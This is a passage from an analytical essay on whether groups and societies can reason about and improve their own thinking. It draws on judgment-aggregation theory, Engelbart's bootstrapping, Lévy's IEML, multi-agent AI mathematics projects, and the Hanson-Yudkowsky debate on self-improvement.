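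To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that separates this activity into thousands of simpler patterns, called features. One feature is active on words like "Oh!", when a speaker is surprised or has just realised something. The researchers strengthened or weakened it while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

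| Setting of the "surprise" feature | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening a single feature associated with surprise doubled a model's accuracy, but it is less clear that conversation was responsible. When Kim and colleagues strengthened a randomly chosen conversational feature, accuracy rose only about four points more than with a random feature unrelated to conversation. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from something particular to surprise. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results against the target almost six more times per puzzle. A person doing sums alone also checks their work after a surprising result, so this checking does not by itself make the model a society.

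A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the conversational form itself helps. Kim and colleagues trained some small models on worked solutions written as dialogues and others on solutions written as monologues, with the same problems and correct answers in both sets. They then trained both groups further by rewarding correct answers. At one stage, the Qwen models that had started with dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, against 28% for those that had started with monologues. For Llama models, the scores later reached 40% and 18%. However, a Qwen model that hadn't been trained on either set of solutions eventually caught up with the dialogue group, and it became more conversational as it did so.

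That last model is also relevant to Heylighen's claim about values. Its reward was a formula that gave nine-tenths of the weight to the correct answer and one-tenth to the right format, and its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%. So when a computer can check the answers, designers can set a goal directly and the model will learn useful habits for reaching it. Heylighen's objection still applies where nobody can write such a formula.

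Evans and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on hard problems. The interventions used much smaller models, mostly on one kind of puzzle, and the evidence about the two large models is statistical.

We could infer little about societies even from a firmer result, because the "voices" in a chain of thought are passages of text from one model. Each is visible to all the others, and they share the same knowledge and goal. A society has to work with people who know different things, want different things, and may hide what they know. Kim and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

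The finding could also support the view that superhuman intelligence would be one machine, because if a single model can produce a useful argument by itself, it needs other people or machines less for this.

### Many copies of one model

The sixty instances of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis can be counted as one machine, because they were all the same model, or as a network, because each ran in its own conversation. Each instance saw only its own instructions and the files it was told to read. Whenever one claimed a theorem, the coordinator sent the proof to other instances, which were told to find the mistake and could not see one another's reports. One of these referees found a gap in the proof for half of the zeros and suggested a repair, which another made rigorous.

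The Fermat project was even more like a society. Agents posted theorems to a shared map of dependencies, and others picked them up, which is close to Heylighen's stigmergy. They also corrected each other. On the third day, one agent told another that it had relied on a false claim about certain series, and the second agent checked the objection and abandoned its planned proof.

Copies can catch one another's mistakes even though they started out identical, but they are less useful than the same number of different minds. Suppose a referee misses a certain kind of error one time in ten. Three referees who make their mistakes independently will all miss it only one time in a thousand, but if they always miss the same errors, three are no better than one. Copies of a model probably fall somewhere in between. In the Riemann work, the instances had only one another as referees, and Claude recommended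 that a human number theorist check the result. Anthropic had two mathematicians examine it, and Claude and another employee produced a version that passed a Lean checker.

Debate can make copies of a model even more alike. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) had ten copies of a small reasoning model answer questions and then either debate the answers or reconsider them alone. At least one copy had the right answer to 75% of the questions before the debate and 73% after it. When the copies worked alone, the figure stayed at 75%. In another comparison, it fell from 93% to 91% with debate and rose to 94% without it, although debate improved the group's overall accuracy there. The differences are small, but they suggest that some copies gave up correct answers after seeing what the others thought. The coordinator's rule against referees reading each other's reports guards against this.

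A superhuman intelligence could therefore be both one machine and a network. Goertzel had proposed such a mixture in his work on the global brain, in which powerful AI systems would purposefully guide the world's computer networks. The remaining dispute is whether people would be a necessary part. In mathematics, at least, they already do much less of the thinking than Heylighen's picture suggests, though they still set the aims and review the results. It also matters how much the network's members differ, because a billion agents that share one model's blind spots could be worse at finding their own errors than a few laboratories that work in different ways.

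The Riemann campaign also included a small improvement in method. The coordinator had inherited 106 ideas from the previous session, and all of them were empty in similar ways. Some restated a known theorem, and others assumed something equivalent to the hypothesis. The coordinator assigned one instance to work out why, and later had another build a tool that tests ideas against mathematical systems in which the Riemann hypothesis is false. An argument that also works in such a system can't be right. Most of the later research instructions drew on this work. By the standard set earlier, this counts as deliberate revision, but the change was easy because a single coordinator wrote everyone's instructions.

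## Can a group reason about its own reasoning?

In the Riemann campaign, a single coordinator could examine the method and change it for everyone. Most groups have no such coordinator. A committee or a country has to rely on many people, each of whom sees only part of its thinking, to find the faults in it. Pettit argues that a group can do this if its members keep track of what the group as a whole believes and have an agreed way to revise it. His critics doubt that the group itself would be doing the reasoning.

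### Rationality without reasoning

Pettit calls an agent rational if its beliefs fit the evidence and one another, and if it acts in line with what it believes and wants. Szigeti's *Why Change the Subject?* (2014) gives Pettit's examples of people who fail at this: paranoid people, who ignore the evidence, and weak-willed people, who don't do what they have concluded they should do.

An agent can meet these standards without knowing that they exist. Pettit (2023) describes a small robot on a table top that looks for fallen cylinders and sets them upright. The robot has a goal and something like beliefs about where the cylinders are, and it acts on them sensibly. But suppose one sensor registers a cylinder as upright while another registers it as fallen. The robot may dither, or its program may favour one sensor, but the robot cannot ask whether the two readings are consistent, so its designer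 would have to find the fault.

People can ask such questions about themselves. Someone who believes that a shop closes at five and that a friend bought bread there at six can notice the conflict and find out which belief is wrong. Pettit reserves "reasoning" for this activity, in which an agent forms beliefs about its own beliefs to make them more rational. Townsend (2013) explains in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that the robot depends on its design to be rational, while a reasoning creature has some control over how rational it is.

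A society could resemble the robot. Its markets and search engines might produce sensible results most of the time, with nobody checking whether they made sense together. It would also be worse off than the robot in one way, because it has no outside designer.

### Three consistent members and an inconsistent committee

A group can hold inconsistent views even when each of its members is consistent. Szigeti illustrates this with a university tenure committee. Three members, A, B and C, must decide whether to give a candidate a permanent post. Under the rules, a candidate qualifies if and only if they are excellent in research, teaching and service.

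| | Excellent research? | Excellent teaching? | Excellent service? | Give tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member finds one weakness and therefore votes against tenure, which is consistent. If the committee votes only on the conclusion, it unanimously rejects the candidate. If it votes on each criterion and applies the rules to the results, it has to grant tenure, although every member thinks this is wrong. If the majority decides all four questions, the committee's answers contradict each other.

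The trouble arises because a different majority supports each criterion. B and C approve of the research, A and C of the teaching, and A and B of the service, so nobody belongs to all three majorities.

A group can follow its members' views on every question, or it can ensure that its own views are consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general version the "discursive dilemma".

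The problem can also build up over time in groups that have no official criteria. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority votes against this, and the party has promised not to borrow, its programme is impossible, even though each vote may have been fair and each member may have had a workable budget in mind.

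### The impossibility theorem

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit proved that no rule can solve the problem while meeting four conditions, all of which seem reasonable:

- The rule works for any combination of members' views, provided that each member is consistent and answers every question.
- All members count equally, so only the number of people who hold a view matters.
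- The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and the same rule applies to every question.
- The group answers every question, and its answers are consistent and include whatever follows logically from them.

The theorem applies whenever a group has to judge two separate claims and also whether both are true. A committee with only two criteria, research and teaching, is enough to show why. Suppose A thinks the candidate excels at both, B only at research, and C only at teaching. Three statements now have exactly two supporters each:

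- The research is excellent (A and B).
- The teaching is excellent (A and C).
- The candidate does not excel at both (B and C).

Since members count equally and the same rule applies to every question, the group must accept all three statements or reject all three. It contradicts itself if it accepts them, and also if it rejects them, because it then has to hold that the research and teaching both fall short and that the candidate excels at both.

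The argument extends to any larger group with an odd number of members. We can add people in pairs, one who thinks the candidate excels at both and one who thinks the candidate excels at neither, and each pair gives every statement one more supporter. In a group with an even number of members, they may split equally over whether the research is excellent. Both answers then have the same support, so the group must accept both or neither.

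A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions, but each option has a drawback. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reports a later proof that if a group drops only the condition that members count equally, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which one person decides everything. The group could instead settle the criteria first and let them determine the conclusion, as the tenure committee might, but members may disagree about which questions should come first.

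Or the group could leave some questions unanswered and accept only claims with overwhelming support. With four connected questions, the accepted claims are guaranteed to be consistent if more than three-quarters of members support each one. Fewer than a quarter then reject any one claim, so at least one member accepts them all. Since that member's views are consistent, the accepted claims are too. With a hundred connected questions, each claim would need more than 99% support, and a large society would agree on almost nothing.

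The remaining way to avoid inconsistency is for members to think alike. Majority voting stays consistent if, for example, an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is to one side of everyone who says no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. List expects inconsistency to be less likely in expert panels than in large, diverse electorates. Relying on members to think alike is a drawback for a society that wants to improve its thinking, because people who think alike tend to miss the same errors, as do copies of one AI model.

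The theorem rules out a guarantee that a group will never contradict itself, but it doesn't show how often real groups do. A group could go for years without its members holding a combination of views that leads to a contradiction.

### How a group could check itself

A committee that always derives its conclusion from the criteria will be consistent, but it may keep a mistake. If all three members are sure the candidate is not good enough, perhaps they should look again at one of the criteria. A person who notices that their beliefs lead to an absurd conclusion can give up one of them instead of accepting the conclusion, and Pettit wants groups to be able to do the same.

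To do this, members need to know what the group already holds and have a procedure for changing it. Pettit's main example is the "straw vote", a vote that the group can still reverse. Szigeti quotes the procedure in full, and the tenure committee could use it as follows.

The committee votes on research, teaching and service, and records three yeses. It then votes on tenure and gets a no. Before accepting this answer, it compares it with the earlier three and finds the conflict. All four answers are now open to revision. The members discuss which answer is most likely wrong and vote on which to reconsider. Suppose they choose teaching. They review the evidence again, C decides that the lectures were good but not excellent, and a new vote goes two to one against. The committee now holds that the candidate is excellent in research and service but not in teaching, and should not get tenure.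 Its views are consistent, and it can explain its decision to the candidate.

If nobody had changed their mind about teaching, the committee would have tried another answer. If every attempt failed, it would have tried to keep the contradiction from affecting other decisions. Pettit accepts that some groups will fail even at this, and may have to give up on the question or disband.

The straw vote is compatible with the theorem because it drops the condition that each answer depends only on the members' views on that question, since the committee reopened the question of teaching because of its answers to the others. It also requires members to be willing to reconsider for the group's sake. They could reverse whichever answer is most convenient, which would make the group consistent but no more likely to be right.

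So far the committee has corrected only its beliefs, but it can use the procedure it applies to candidates to examine claims about its own method. Suppose it has always accepted that student ratings identify excellent teachers. It has recorded that its last ten appointees had top ratings, but it now concludes that five of them teach badly. These claims cannot all be true. If the committee decides that the ratings are at fault and stops relying on them, it has reasoned about its own reasoning and made a deliberate revision to its method.

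### Self-organizing and self-governing groups

A group is self-organizing if order arises from its members' separate actions, without anyone attending to the whole. It is self-governing if members monitor the group's views and intentionally correct them. Pettit's argument implies that a group should not count on self-organization to keep its judgments on connected questions consistent. So even if a society's coordination emerges unplanned, as Heylighen expects, its rationality may not.

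Wikipedia shows why it is hard for a group to reason about its own reasoning. The people who edit an article on a war may settle on one date for a battle, while those who edit a general's biography settle on another. Both articles can improve with every edit, but they will still contradict each other until somebody reads both.

Heylighen could reply that such readers turn up without anyone appointing them. That is true, and it means a group can begin to govern itself without a central plan. Coordination through traces can bring the two articles to a reader's attention, but the correction still depends on that person comparing the group's claims and seeing that they conflict.

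Unplanned rationality is possible, because evolution produced animals that behave quite rationally without reasoning about their beliefs. But selection requires competitors, and a single global society has none. After a technological singularity, new questions would also arise faster than selection could shape the society to handle them.

### Do only individuals reason?

Szigeti agrees that a group can have beliefs that none of its members hold, and that it can be irrational when all of them are rational. But he denies that the group itself ever does anything about its irrationality: "Groups can be rational or irrational, but they do not reason."

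His argument starts from a claim Pettit accepts, that "whatever a group agent does is done by individual agents". Reasons guide actions, and if only individuals act, a reason can have an effect only by guiding some individual. Any supposed reason for the group must therefore also be a reason for at least one person.

Szigeti thinks two kinds of individual reason can explain everything Pettit describes. Self-regarding reasons concern a person's private aims. Group-regarding reasons concern what a person should do as a member, given what the others are doing. For example, lifting one end of a stretcher makes sense only if somebody is willing to lift the other, but each carrier still has their own reason to lift. Similarly, C reconsidered the candidate's teaching because C wanted the committee to work. On this view, the straw vote helps individuals reason about the group but does not create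 another reasoner.

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen wrote that groups stay rational by choosing to settle the criteria first. Szigeti asks how they made that choice. If a group is rational only when it uses the right procedure, it must have used the right procedure to choose that procedure, and so on without end. He allows that the straw vote avoids some of the difficulties, because it repairs contradictions after they appear. A group can therefore start with a poor method and improve it, as people do.

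The dispute is also about who is to blame when a group fails. Suppose a committee discovers a harmful contradiction in its views, holds a straw vote, and fails to resolve it because no member will change position. Szigeti would hold the members responsible, equally or according to how good their reasons were. He worries that blaming "the committee" lets them escape blame themselves. Pettit has the opposite worry, that people could set up an organization to do something bad and arrange it so that no individual is fully to blame.

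Pettit could accept that every group reason works through some individual's reason and still deny that this settles whether the group itself reasons. In a large organization, one person keeps the records, another notices that two policies conflict, and a third changes one of them. Each has a reason to do their part, but none of them carries out the whole correction. Calling the correction the organization's reasoning identifies a pattern that would continue if other people took over all three jobs.

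Szigeti has an answer to this too, since he distinguishes a group that reasons as a single agent from individuals who reason jointly, like detectives on the same case. He objects only to the first. Both philosophers can therefore accept that people working together may find and correct a group's errors. They disagree only about whether the group then counts as a reasoner in addition to its members, which doesn't seem to affect how well the correction works.

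### How could a group start reasoning?

Townsend raises a different problem for Pettit's view that a collection of people becomes an agent by starting to reason as a group. If reasoning is something agents do, the group would apparently have to be an agent already.

The first question is why a group of people should care about being consistent. Townsend imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether to show Olympic diving in place of *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. A majority wants the diving to replace one of them, but for each programme, a majority opposes dropping it. This has the same structure as the tenure case, yet nobody would accuse the viewers of being irrational. They disagree, and the station has to deal with it. If the three bought the station together, they would have to resolve the contradiction themselves.

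Pettit can explain the difference without assuming that the owners already have a group mind. They share what philosophers call a joint intention. Each intends that they run the station together, and intends to do their part, because they believe the others intend the same, and all are aware of this. Since they cannot carry out a contradictory schedule, each has a reason to want the group's decisions to be consistent. Townsend accepts that this may explain the pressure on them.

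Townsend is less convinced that they could respond to it. Pettit replies that members act jointly to set up goals and procedures, which brings the group agent into existence. Townsend objects that people who take part in group reasoning act as machinery inside a larger agent, and that nobody can intend to play such a role. He compares this to wanting to discover a partner's affair purely by accident. A person can wish for this but can't set out to do it, because a discovery made through deliberate steps wouldn't be purely accidental.

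The comparison is not very persuasive. Taking part in a straw vote does not spoil it, and people often intend to let a procedure override their own judgment, as two companies do when they agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. Pettit could add that the change is gradual. The first time a committee finds a contradiction in its record, a few members may notice it and persuade the rest to vote again. If they then make this a rule, train new members to follow it and come to rely on it, the committee acquires a new capacity without a group agent having to exist at the start.

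Townsend suggests another solution, based on recognition by others. People sometimes become trustworthy because someone trusts them, and a group might similarly become an agent partly because outsiders treat it as one. If customers and courts expect a company to explain how its latest decision fits its earlier promises, its members have to keep track of both. This seems plausible for companies and for states, which answer to other states. It would work less well for a global society, which has nobody outside it to demand an explanation.

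A later paper by Townsend, *Groups with minds of their own making*, criticises Pettit's account of making up one's mind. Pettit treats it as self-regulation, in which an agent monitors its beliefs and acts to change them. Townsend thinks this fits the members of an organized group, who can only monitor the group's beliefs and try to influence them from a distance. It fits individual people badly, because someone who decides that something is true normally believes it at once. People need Pettit's kind of control only when this fails. A gambler may know that a run of red does not make black more likely, but still feel at the roulette table that it does, and so has to manage the belief from the outside, perhaps by staying away from casinos. The philosopher Richard Moran holds that people make up their minds by settling a question on the relevant considerations, and Townsend argues that this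 account could usefully be extended to groups.

The distance between members and the group's beliefs may even help a group improve its thinking. The gambler who avoids casinos has identified a bad habit of thought and found a way around it. A member who does not automatically share the group's beliefs may also find it easier to question how the group reached them.

### Which parts of a society can do this?

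Pettit's conditions exclude most of what people call a society. Pettit says that pedestrians on a street have no shared purpose, and neither do people who speak the same language or meet in an Internet chat group, although they do influence one another. His examples of groups with a purpose include juries, churches, political parties, museums and states. He holds that the states that rule societies also operate as group agents.

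A group with a purpose must also keep a record of its judgments, have people who check them against one another, and be able to change them. A court comes close when it compares a new ruling with its earlier ones. A parliament can repeal a law that conflicts with another. A scientific academy can meet these conditions when it issues a joint report, but the scientific community as a whole does not vote, and two fields can rely on incompatible assumptions for as long as nobody has to combine them. The global brain, as Heylighen describes it, meets even fewer of these conditions, because it has plenty of records but no agreed judgments and no procedure for revising them.

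A society could still correct much of its thinking through bodies like these, with courts examining the law and academies examining research. But as with the tenure committee, consistent parts do not guarantee a consistent whole. A finance ministry may plan for the population to shrink while a housing ministry plans for it to grow. Each plan can pass every check within its own ministry, and the contradiction will remain until someone compares the two.

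Such comparisons also become harder as a society grows. Three judgments can conflict even when any two of them are compatible, so checking pairs is not enough. A thousand judgments form about 166 million sets of three. Computers can search that many, but only after people have stated the judgments precisely enough to compare. Lévy proposes tools for group self-observation to help members see what their group thinks, but seeing a contradiction does not give anyone the authority to resolve it.

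If Szigeti is right, no society has ever reasoned or ever will. We can still ask whether a society can improve its own thinking, because deliberate revision requires only that people find a fault in the shared method and change the method because of it. They can do this for group-regarding reasons without the society being an agent. But if he is right, it is not enough to say that society should notice its mistakes. On his account, an error that no individual could have been expected to notice is nobody's fault, and no one will correct it unless a particular person has both the information to see it and a reason to act.

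## How could a society set out to improve its thinking?

If correcting an error takes a particular person who can see it and has a reason to act, a society could make finding errors part of some people's jobs. Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse, argued for something like this for half a century. He ran a laboratory on his principles, and in 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated why it hadn't achieved more. Lévy, the theorist of collective intelligence, has concentrated on helping people see the errors, and built an artificial language that he hopes will show communities how their ideas fit together.

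### Engelbart's three levels

Engelbart's *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2003) divides the work of any organization into three levels. A is its main task, B is improving how it does A, and C is improving how it does B.

One of Engelbart's examples is the Global Disaster Information Network, a consortium of regional and local disaster-response organizations. Its members found computers useful but had great difficulty sharing information between different systems, and emails during a disaster were too chaotic to give anyone a clear picture. Engelbart doesn't sort the network's activities into levels, but we can imagine how the levels would work in a flood.

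Sending boats to stranded families is A-level work. The regional agency does B-level work when it later asks why two boats went to the same street and introduces a shared list of calls. At the C level, the consortium compares reviews from twenty regions and discovers that six of them had solved the same problem years ago. The others never heard about it because each region keeps its reviews in its own format, where nobody else can search them. So the consortium builds a common archive, and its members agree to search it before they redesign a procedure. The archive lets every later review start from what other regions have learned, though it doesn't rescue anyone directly.

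Engelbart expected the returns on B-level work to fall eventually, and he asked how an organization could get more out of it. He compared improving C-level work to compound interest, because it makes B more productive, which in turn makes A more productive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an organization's capability starts at 1 and B-level work raises it by 5% a year. C-level work might raise that growth rate by a tenth once, to 5.5%, or by a tenth every year.

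| Growth in capability | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every year | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 5.5% every year | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 5% at first, with the rate rising by a tenth each year | 2.1 | 14 |

A single success at the C level hardly matters. The large number in the last row requires C-level work to succeed year after year, until capability is growing by about 31% a year. Engelbart offers no measurements showing that any organization has kept this up.

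Engelbart explained why organizations neglect C. Companies listen to their existing customers, who ask for better versions of what they already have. In his example, a company whose customers all ride tricycles will make more comfortable tricycles and never a bicycle. He also blamed the demand that software be easy to use. A website for finding knowledge had decided not to offer some of its more powerful search tools because test users found them difficult. He thought people who work with knowledge should expect to train, as cyclists do.

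Since the market wouldn't pay for C-level work, he wanted governments and industry consortia to fund it. Competitors can share this work because it improves conditions for all of them. His examples are the US Defense Department's early investment in what became the Internet, and the companies, some of them rivals, that worked together on ISO 9000, a set of quality standards. These examples show that competitors can cooperate on methods. But he picked them after they had succeeded, so we can't learn from them how often such investments fail.

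### Using what you build

An improvement community, in Engelbart's terms, is any group trying to improve something together, such as medical researchers looking for a cure. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *About Networked Improvement Communities (NICs)*, it becomes a *networked* improvement community when it also works on how it improves things. Several of these communities can form an alliance to share their C-level work. The Institute's *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement* argues that this is feasible because most C-level work is generic, and that pooling it leaves each member more money for its own A- and B-level work.

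Engelbart thought C-level work needed different habits from B-level work. An organization working at the B level chooses one design and carries it out, so it wouldn't install two accounting systems to find out which is better. But he thought C-level work should involve several groups trying different routes to the same goal and constantly telling each other what they are learning. They should keep their discussions and results in a shared store where everyone can read, add and link material, and apply each discovery to their own work straight away.

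Engelbart called this last habit bootstrapping, the strategy of using improved tools and methods to improve the work of improvement itself. It suits an alliance of this kind especially well, because a team that designs better ways of working together can use every one of them in its own work.

Engelbart's laboratory at SRI, a research institute in California, worked this way. In the mid-1960s, more than twenty years before the web, his team built a computer system called NLS, with a mouse, windows and linked documents, and used it for their own research. They needed the links to keep track of their work. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system to about a thousand computer professionals. According to the Institute's *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ*, people outside the laboratory then began to use NLS and helped the team decide what to improve.

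The outside users mattered because people who build a tool are unusual judges of it. The team expected everyone to learn a one-handed keyboard on which the typist presses several keys at once, like a chord on a piano. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that the mouse spread but this keyboard did not.

Engelbart also insisted that tools and human practices have to develop together. *Doug Engelbart, Human Systems, Tribes, and Collective Wisdom* gives Wikipedia as the best example, since it combined new software with new ways for strangers to work together. The essay concedes that this example is about twenty years old. Engelbart said in 2003 that computing had made enormous progress, but the really large benefit, helping groups of people solve hard problems, had still not come.

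### Lévy's language for ideas

Engelbart's shared archive would help a community find what it has written, but it might still not see how its ideas are connected. Lévy thinks seeing those connections takes a new system of symbols. In his account, writing put ideas outside the mind, where people could criticize them, and printing later supported the rise of experimental science. Computers now hold a vast record of what communities say and do. He expects people to use this record to observe and map their own collective thinking, and he calls this reflexive collective intelligence.

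This record uses many languages and incompatible classification systems, and ideas don't have addresses the way web pages do. If one clinic files a symptom under "hearing voices" and another under "auditory hallucination", a program that only compares words will miss the connection. So Lévy invented IEML, the Information Economy MetaLanguage, in which a computer can work out how concepts are related from the way they are written.

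IEML starts from six basic symbols: emptiness, virtual, actual, sign, being and thing. In *Semantic Computing with IEML*, Lévy (2022) combines the last three in pairs to make nine broad concepts. The order matters, so "sign" followed by "being" gives language, while "being" followed by "sign" gives society.

| | with sign | with being | with thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | reflection | language | memory |
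| **Being** | society | emotion | world |
| **Thing** | truth | life | space |

Each of the nine has its own letter, such as *b* for language and *t* for memory, which Lévy combines with other letters. Adding *a*, for commitment, produces social roles, so *b* with *a* is the storyteller and *t* with *a* is the scribe. A program can use the letters alone to identify both as social roles and to connect the scribe with memory, whereas the spelling of the English word "scribe" shows neither.

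About 3,000 such words, arranged in 120 tables, can be combined into sentences that express any other concept. A single rule can also create many connections, for instance by marking "to the right" as the contrary of "to the left" and doing the same for other pairs of opposites. Users wouldn't have to learn any of this, because software would show them the map in their own language.

This might help, for example, a city whose planners have written hundreds of reports on traffic. A map of the reports could show that they nearly always connect congestion with road width and hardly ever with rents, although high rents may be forcing people to live far from work. No single report would reveal this habit of thought. The planners would still have to investigate whether rents matter, since the map wouldn't show that.

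They would also depend on whoever had translated the reports into IEML. Another translator might have coded "people live too far out" as a fact about housing, and the gap would not have appeared. The basic concepts aren't neutral either, since not everyone would agree that truth results from combining "thing" with "sign". Lévy replies that the shared code fixes only the building blocks, which people can use to describe the same data from many points of view. This leaves room for disagreements that people already know about, but it does less to expose an assumption that everyone shares, because they will all code it the same way.

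### What Lévy built, and who used it

Lévy has finished the language itself. The project's *History* traces the idea to his 1994 book on collective intelligence. Canadian public programmes paid for the work from 2002 to 2016, and volunteers later contributed. In 2020, Lévy wrote that the grammar was stable but that the full platform for sharing and exploring concepts would take a team of programmers another year. He founded a company that November. By 2022 the project had a complete dictionary, a program that analyses IEML sentences, and an editor. The *History* lists no later version of the editor.

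Adoption seems to have been very low. Ecosyste.ms' *IEMLdev / ieml-language*, an entry in an index of open-source software, shows that only 20 people had starred (bookmarked) the language's database on GitHub and that nobody had added to it for over four years. This is a crude measure, because people could use the language without visiting that page, but Lévy also describes the benefits as what IEML would bring "if it was adopted". He has used it to model a few fields, including mental health. Those models show what the language can express, but showing that it brings these benefits would take a community using it to correct its own thinking.

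Like IEML, the proof-checking language Lean is formal and hard to learn, yet mathematicians have built a large shared library in it. One likely reason is that Lean is useful to a single person from the first day, since it checks their proofs even if nobody else uses it. Most of IEML's benefits come only after many communities have coded their documents in it, so nobody has much reason to be the first to use it.

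Progress in AI has also removed part of the motive for creating a special language. Lévy argued in 2022 that machine learning would work better if models processed IEML instead of ordinary words. Models trained largely on ordinary text can now translate between vocabularies and prove theorems, so computers evidently don't need a special language to work with meaning. His argument about transparency has held up better. Anyone can inspect the rule that connects two concepts in IEML, but it is very hard to find out how a large AI model connects them.

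### Why Engelbart's team did not pull ahead

Low adoption can't explain Engelbart's case, because the mouse and linked documents eventually became widespread. Hanson wanted to know why Engelbart's team gained so little from having them first. Hanson and Yudkowsky later published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements secret, and repeats this until its costs are so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest attempt he knew of was Engelbart's. Engelbart had a skilled team, an explicit plan for using tools to improve tools, and a remarkably accurate idea of what those tools would be. Hanson credited Engelbart with never claiming that his team would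 take over the world.

According to Hanson's *Friendly Teams*, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The team's tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He then asked why anyone should expect a small group of AI minds to improve itself and take over if UberTool could not.

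The Engelbart Institute instead says that innovation stopped only when sponsors moved their money to office automation, personal computers and artificial intelligence. If so, the experiment ended early, and we can learn less from it about how far bootstrapping could have gone. But the team had worked with its own tools for several years by then. If the tools had made the team many times more productive than its rivals, it would probably have found another sponsor more easily.

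Yudkowsky agreed that the plan would have failed, but for reasons that he thought would not apply to AI. In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", he argued that Engelbart had underestimated how much thinking people do without noticing it. A writer notices the effort of retyping a page, but not the mental processes that produce a good argument. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into using the typewriter, software that he expected to make writers 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive. Yudkowsky also argued that no software could make an average user as capable as Engelbart.

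Even a large gain may not lead to further gains. Yudkowsky gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form that computers can run. Compiling its own code may make it 50% faster, but doing so again changes nothing, because the faster compiler is no better at finding improvements. He compared self-improvement to a chain reaction in uranium, which continues only if each split atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. In one of his examples, a team becomes 50% more productive, which leads to a further gain of 10% and then one of 1%. The process then stops, with the team about 67% more productive than at the start.

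He also pointed out that a small team produces few of the improvements it uses. If 99% of them come from outside, doubling or halving the team's own productivity barely changes how fast it advances, and a 50% gain in productivity speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. Engelbart could write better software, but he still had to buy hardware and electricity from other companies and could do nothing to improve them.

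Hanson had already objected to an earlier version of this argument, in which Yudkowsky put the advantage of a computer at about 10%. Hanson asked whether he really thought modern office workers were only 10% more productive than those of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only the part of the gain that goes into making better tools. The distinction is fair, but neither of them measured that part. The tenfold overestimate is an illustration, and Yudkowsky admitted to "reading heavily between the lines" of a single paper by Engelbart.

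The objection about outside progress doesn't apply to a global society, because it produces all the improvements it uses, while a laboratory may produce 1% of them. Hanson's objection is also weaker, because a society already contains the large community of makers and users that he thought Engelbart's team lacked. So Engelbart's failure to improve faster than the rest of the world is poor evidence about whether the world could carry out his plan. The problem of hidden mental work remains, since people with better software still have the same brains.

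### Did the computing industry carry out the plan?

Some readers thought the world had already carried it out. One replied to Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias that the UberTool existed and consisted of computers, the Internet and Google. Nobody could place two billion transistors on a new chip without using the current generation of chips. On this view, Engelbart's team failed to pull ahead because everyone else joined in.

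Tim Tyler developed the same idea in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. According to Tyler, Good's argument requires only an intelligent system that can modify itself, not a machine more intelligent than any person. He argued that people and their machines together already form such a system, since machines help to design machines, check programs for errors, and translate high-level instructions into code. Tyler expected people to leave this process gradually, reviewing the machines' work less and less often as they came to trust it.

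Yudkowsky accepted that humanity was improving extremely fast compared with the rest of the biosphere. But he wanted to know whether a single AI could improve that fast compared with humanity, and he thought it silly to treat the two cases as equivalent. He granted that the computer mouse "did take over the world", as part of a broad, slow process that mixed into ordinary economic growth.

They were answering different questions, and Tyler's is closer to the question of how a society could improve its own thinking. In a later discussion on Overcoming Bias, a reader criticized Yudkowsky for looking only at neurons, which hardly change, when people also think with their culture and machinery. Hanson had likewise asked why only changes to "mental architecture" should count as recursive. If the thinker is a society, its architecture includes its records and its rules for settling disputes, which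 people can change without altering anyone's brain.

The computing industry carried out only part of Engelbart's plan. It bootstraps by using its products to make better products, but faster chips help people spread bad methods as readily as good ones. Each company mostly works on what it can sell, and nobody directs the industry as a whole towards better collective reasoning.

### When AI systems do the improving

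Yudkowsky allowed that UberTool might succeed if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual work that people did outside the company. In late 2026, AI systems were doing some of this work.

In the Riemann campaign, proving theorems was A-level work, and finding out why the inherited ideas had failed was B-level work. C-level work would mean comparing many such campaigns, finding out which ways of diagnosing failure led to the best research, and changing how later coordinators diagnose it.

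AI could do work that Engelbart's software could not. A word processor leaves the writer to think of the argument, but an AI model can propose one, and engineers can change the model if its arguments are poor. AI agents could also be another source of Hanson's thousands of small insights. If ten thousand agents use a tool and report every difficulty, its makers may learn within days what once took a community of users years to discover. Whether such gains would continue depends on how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find.

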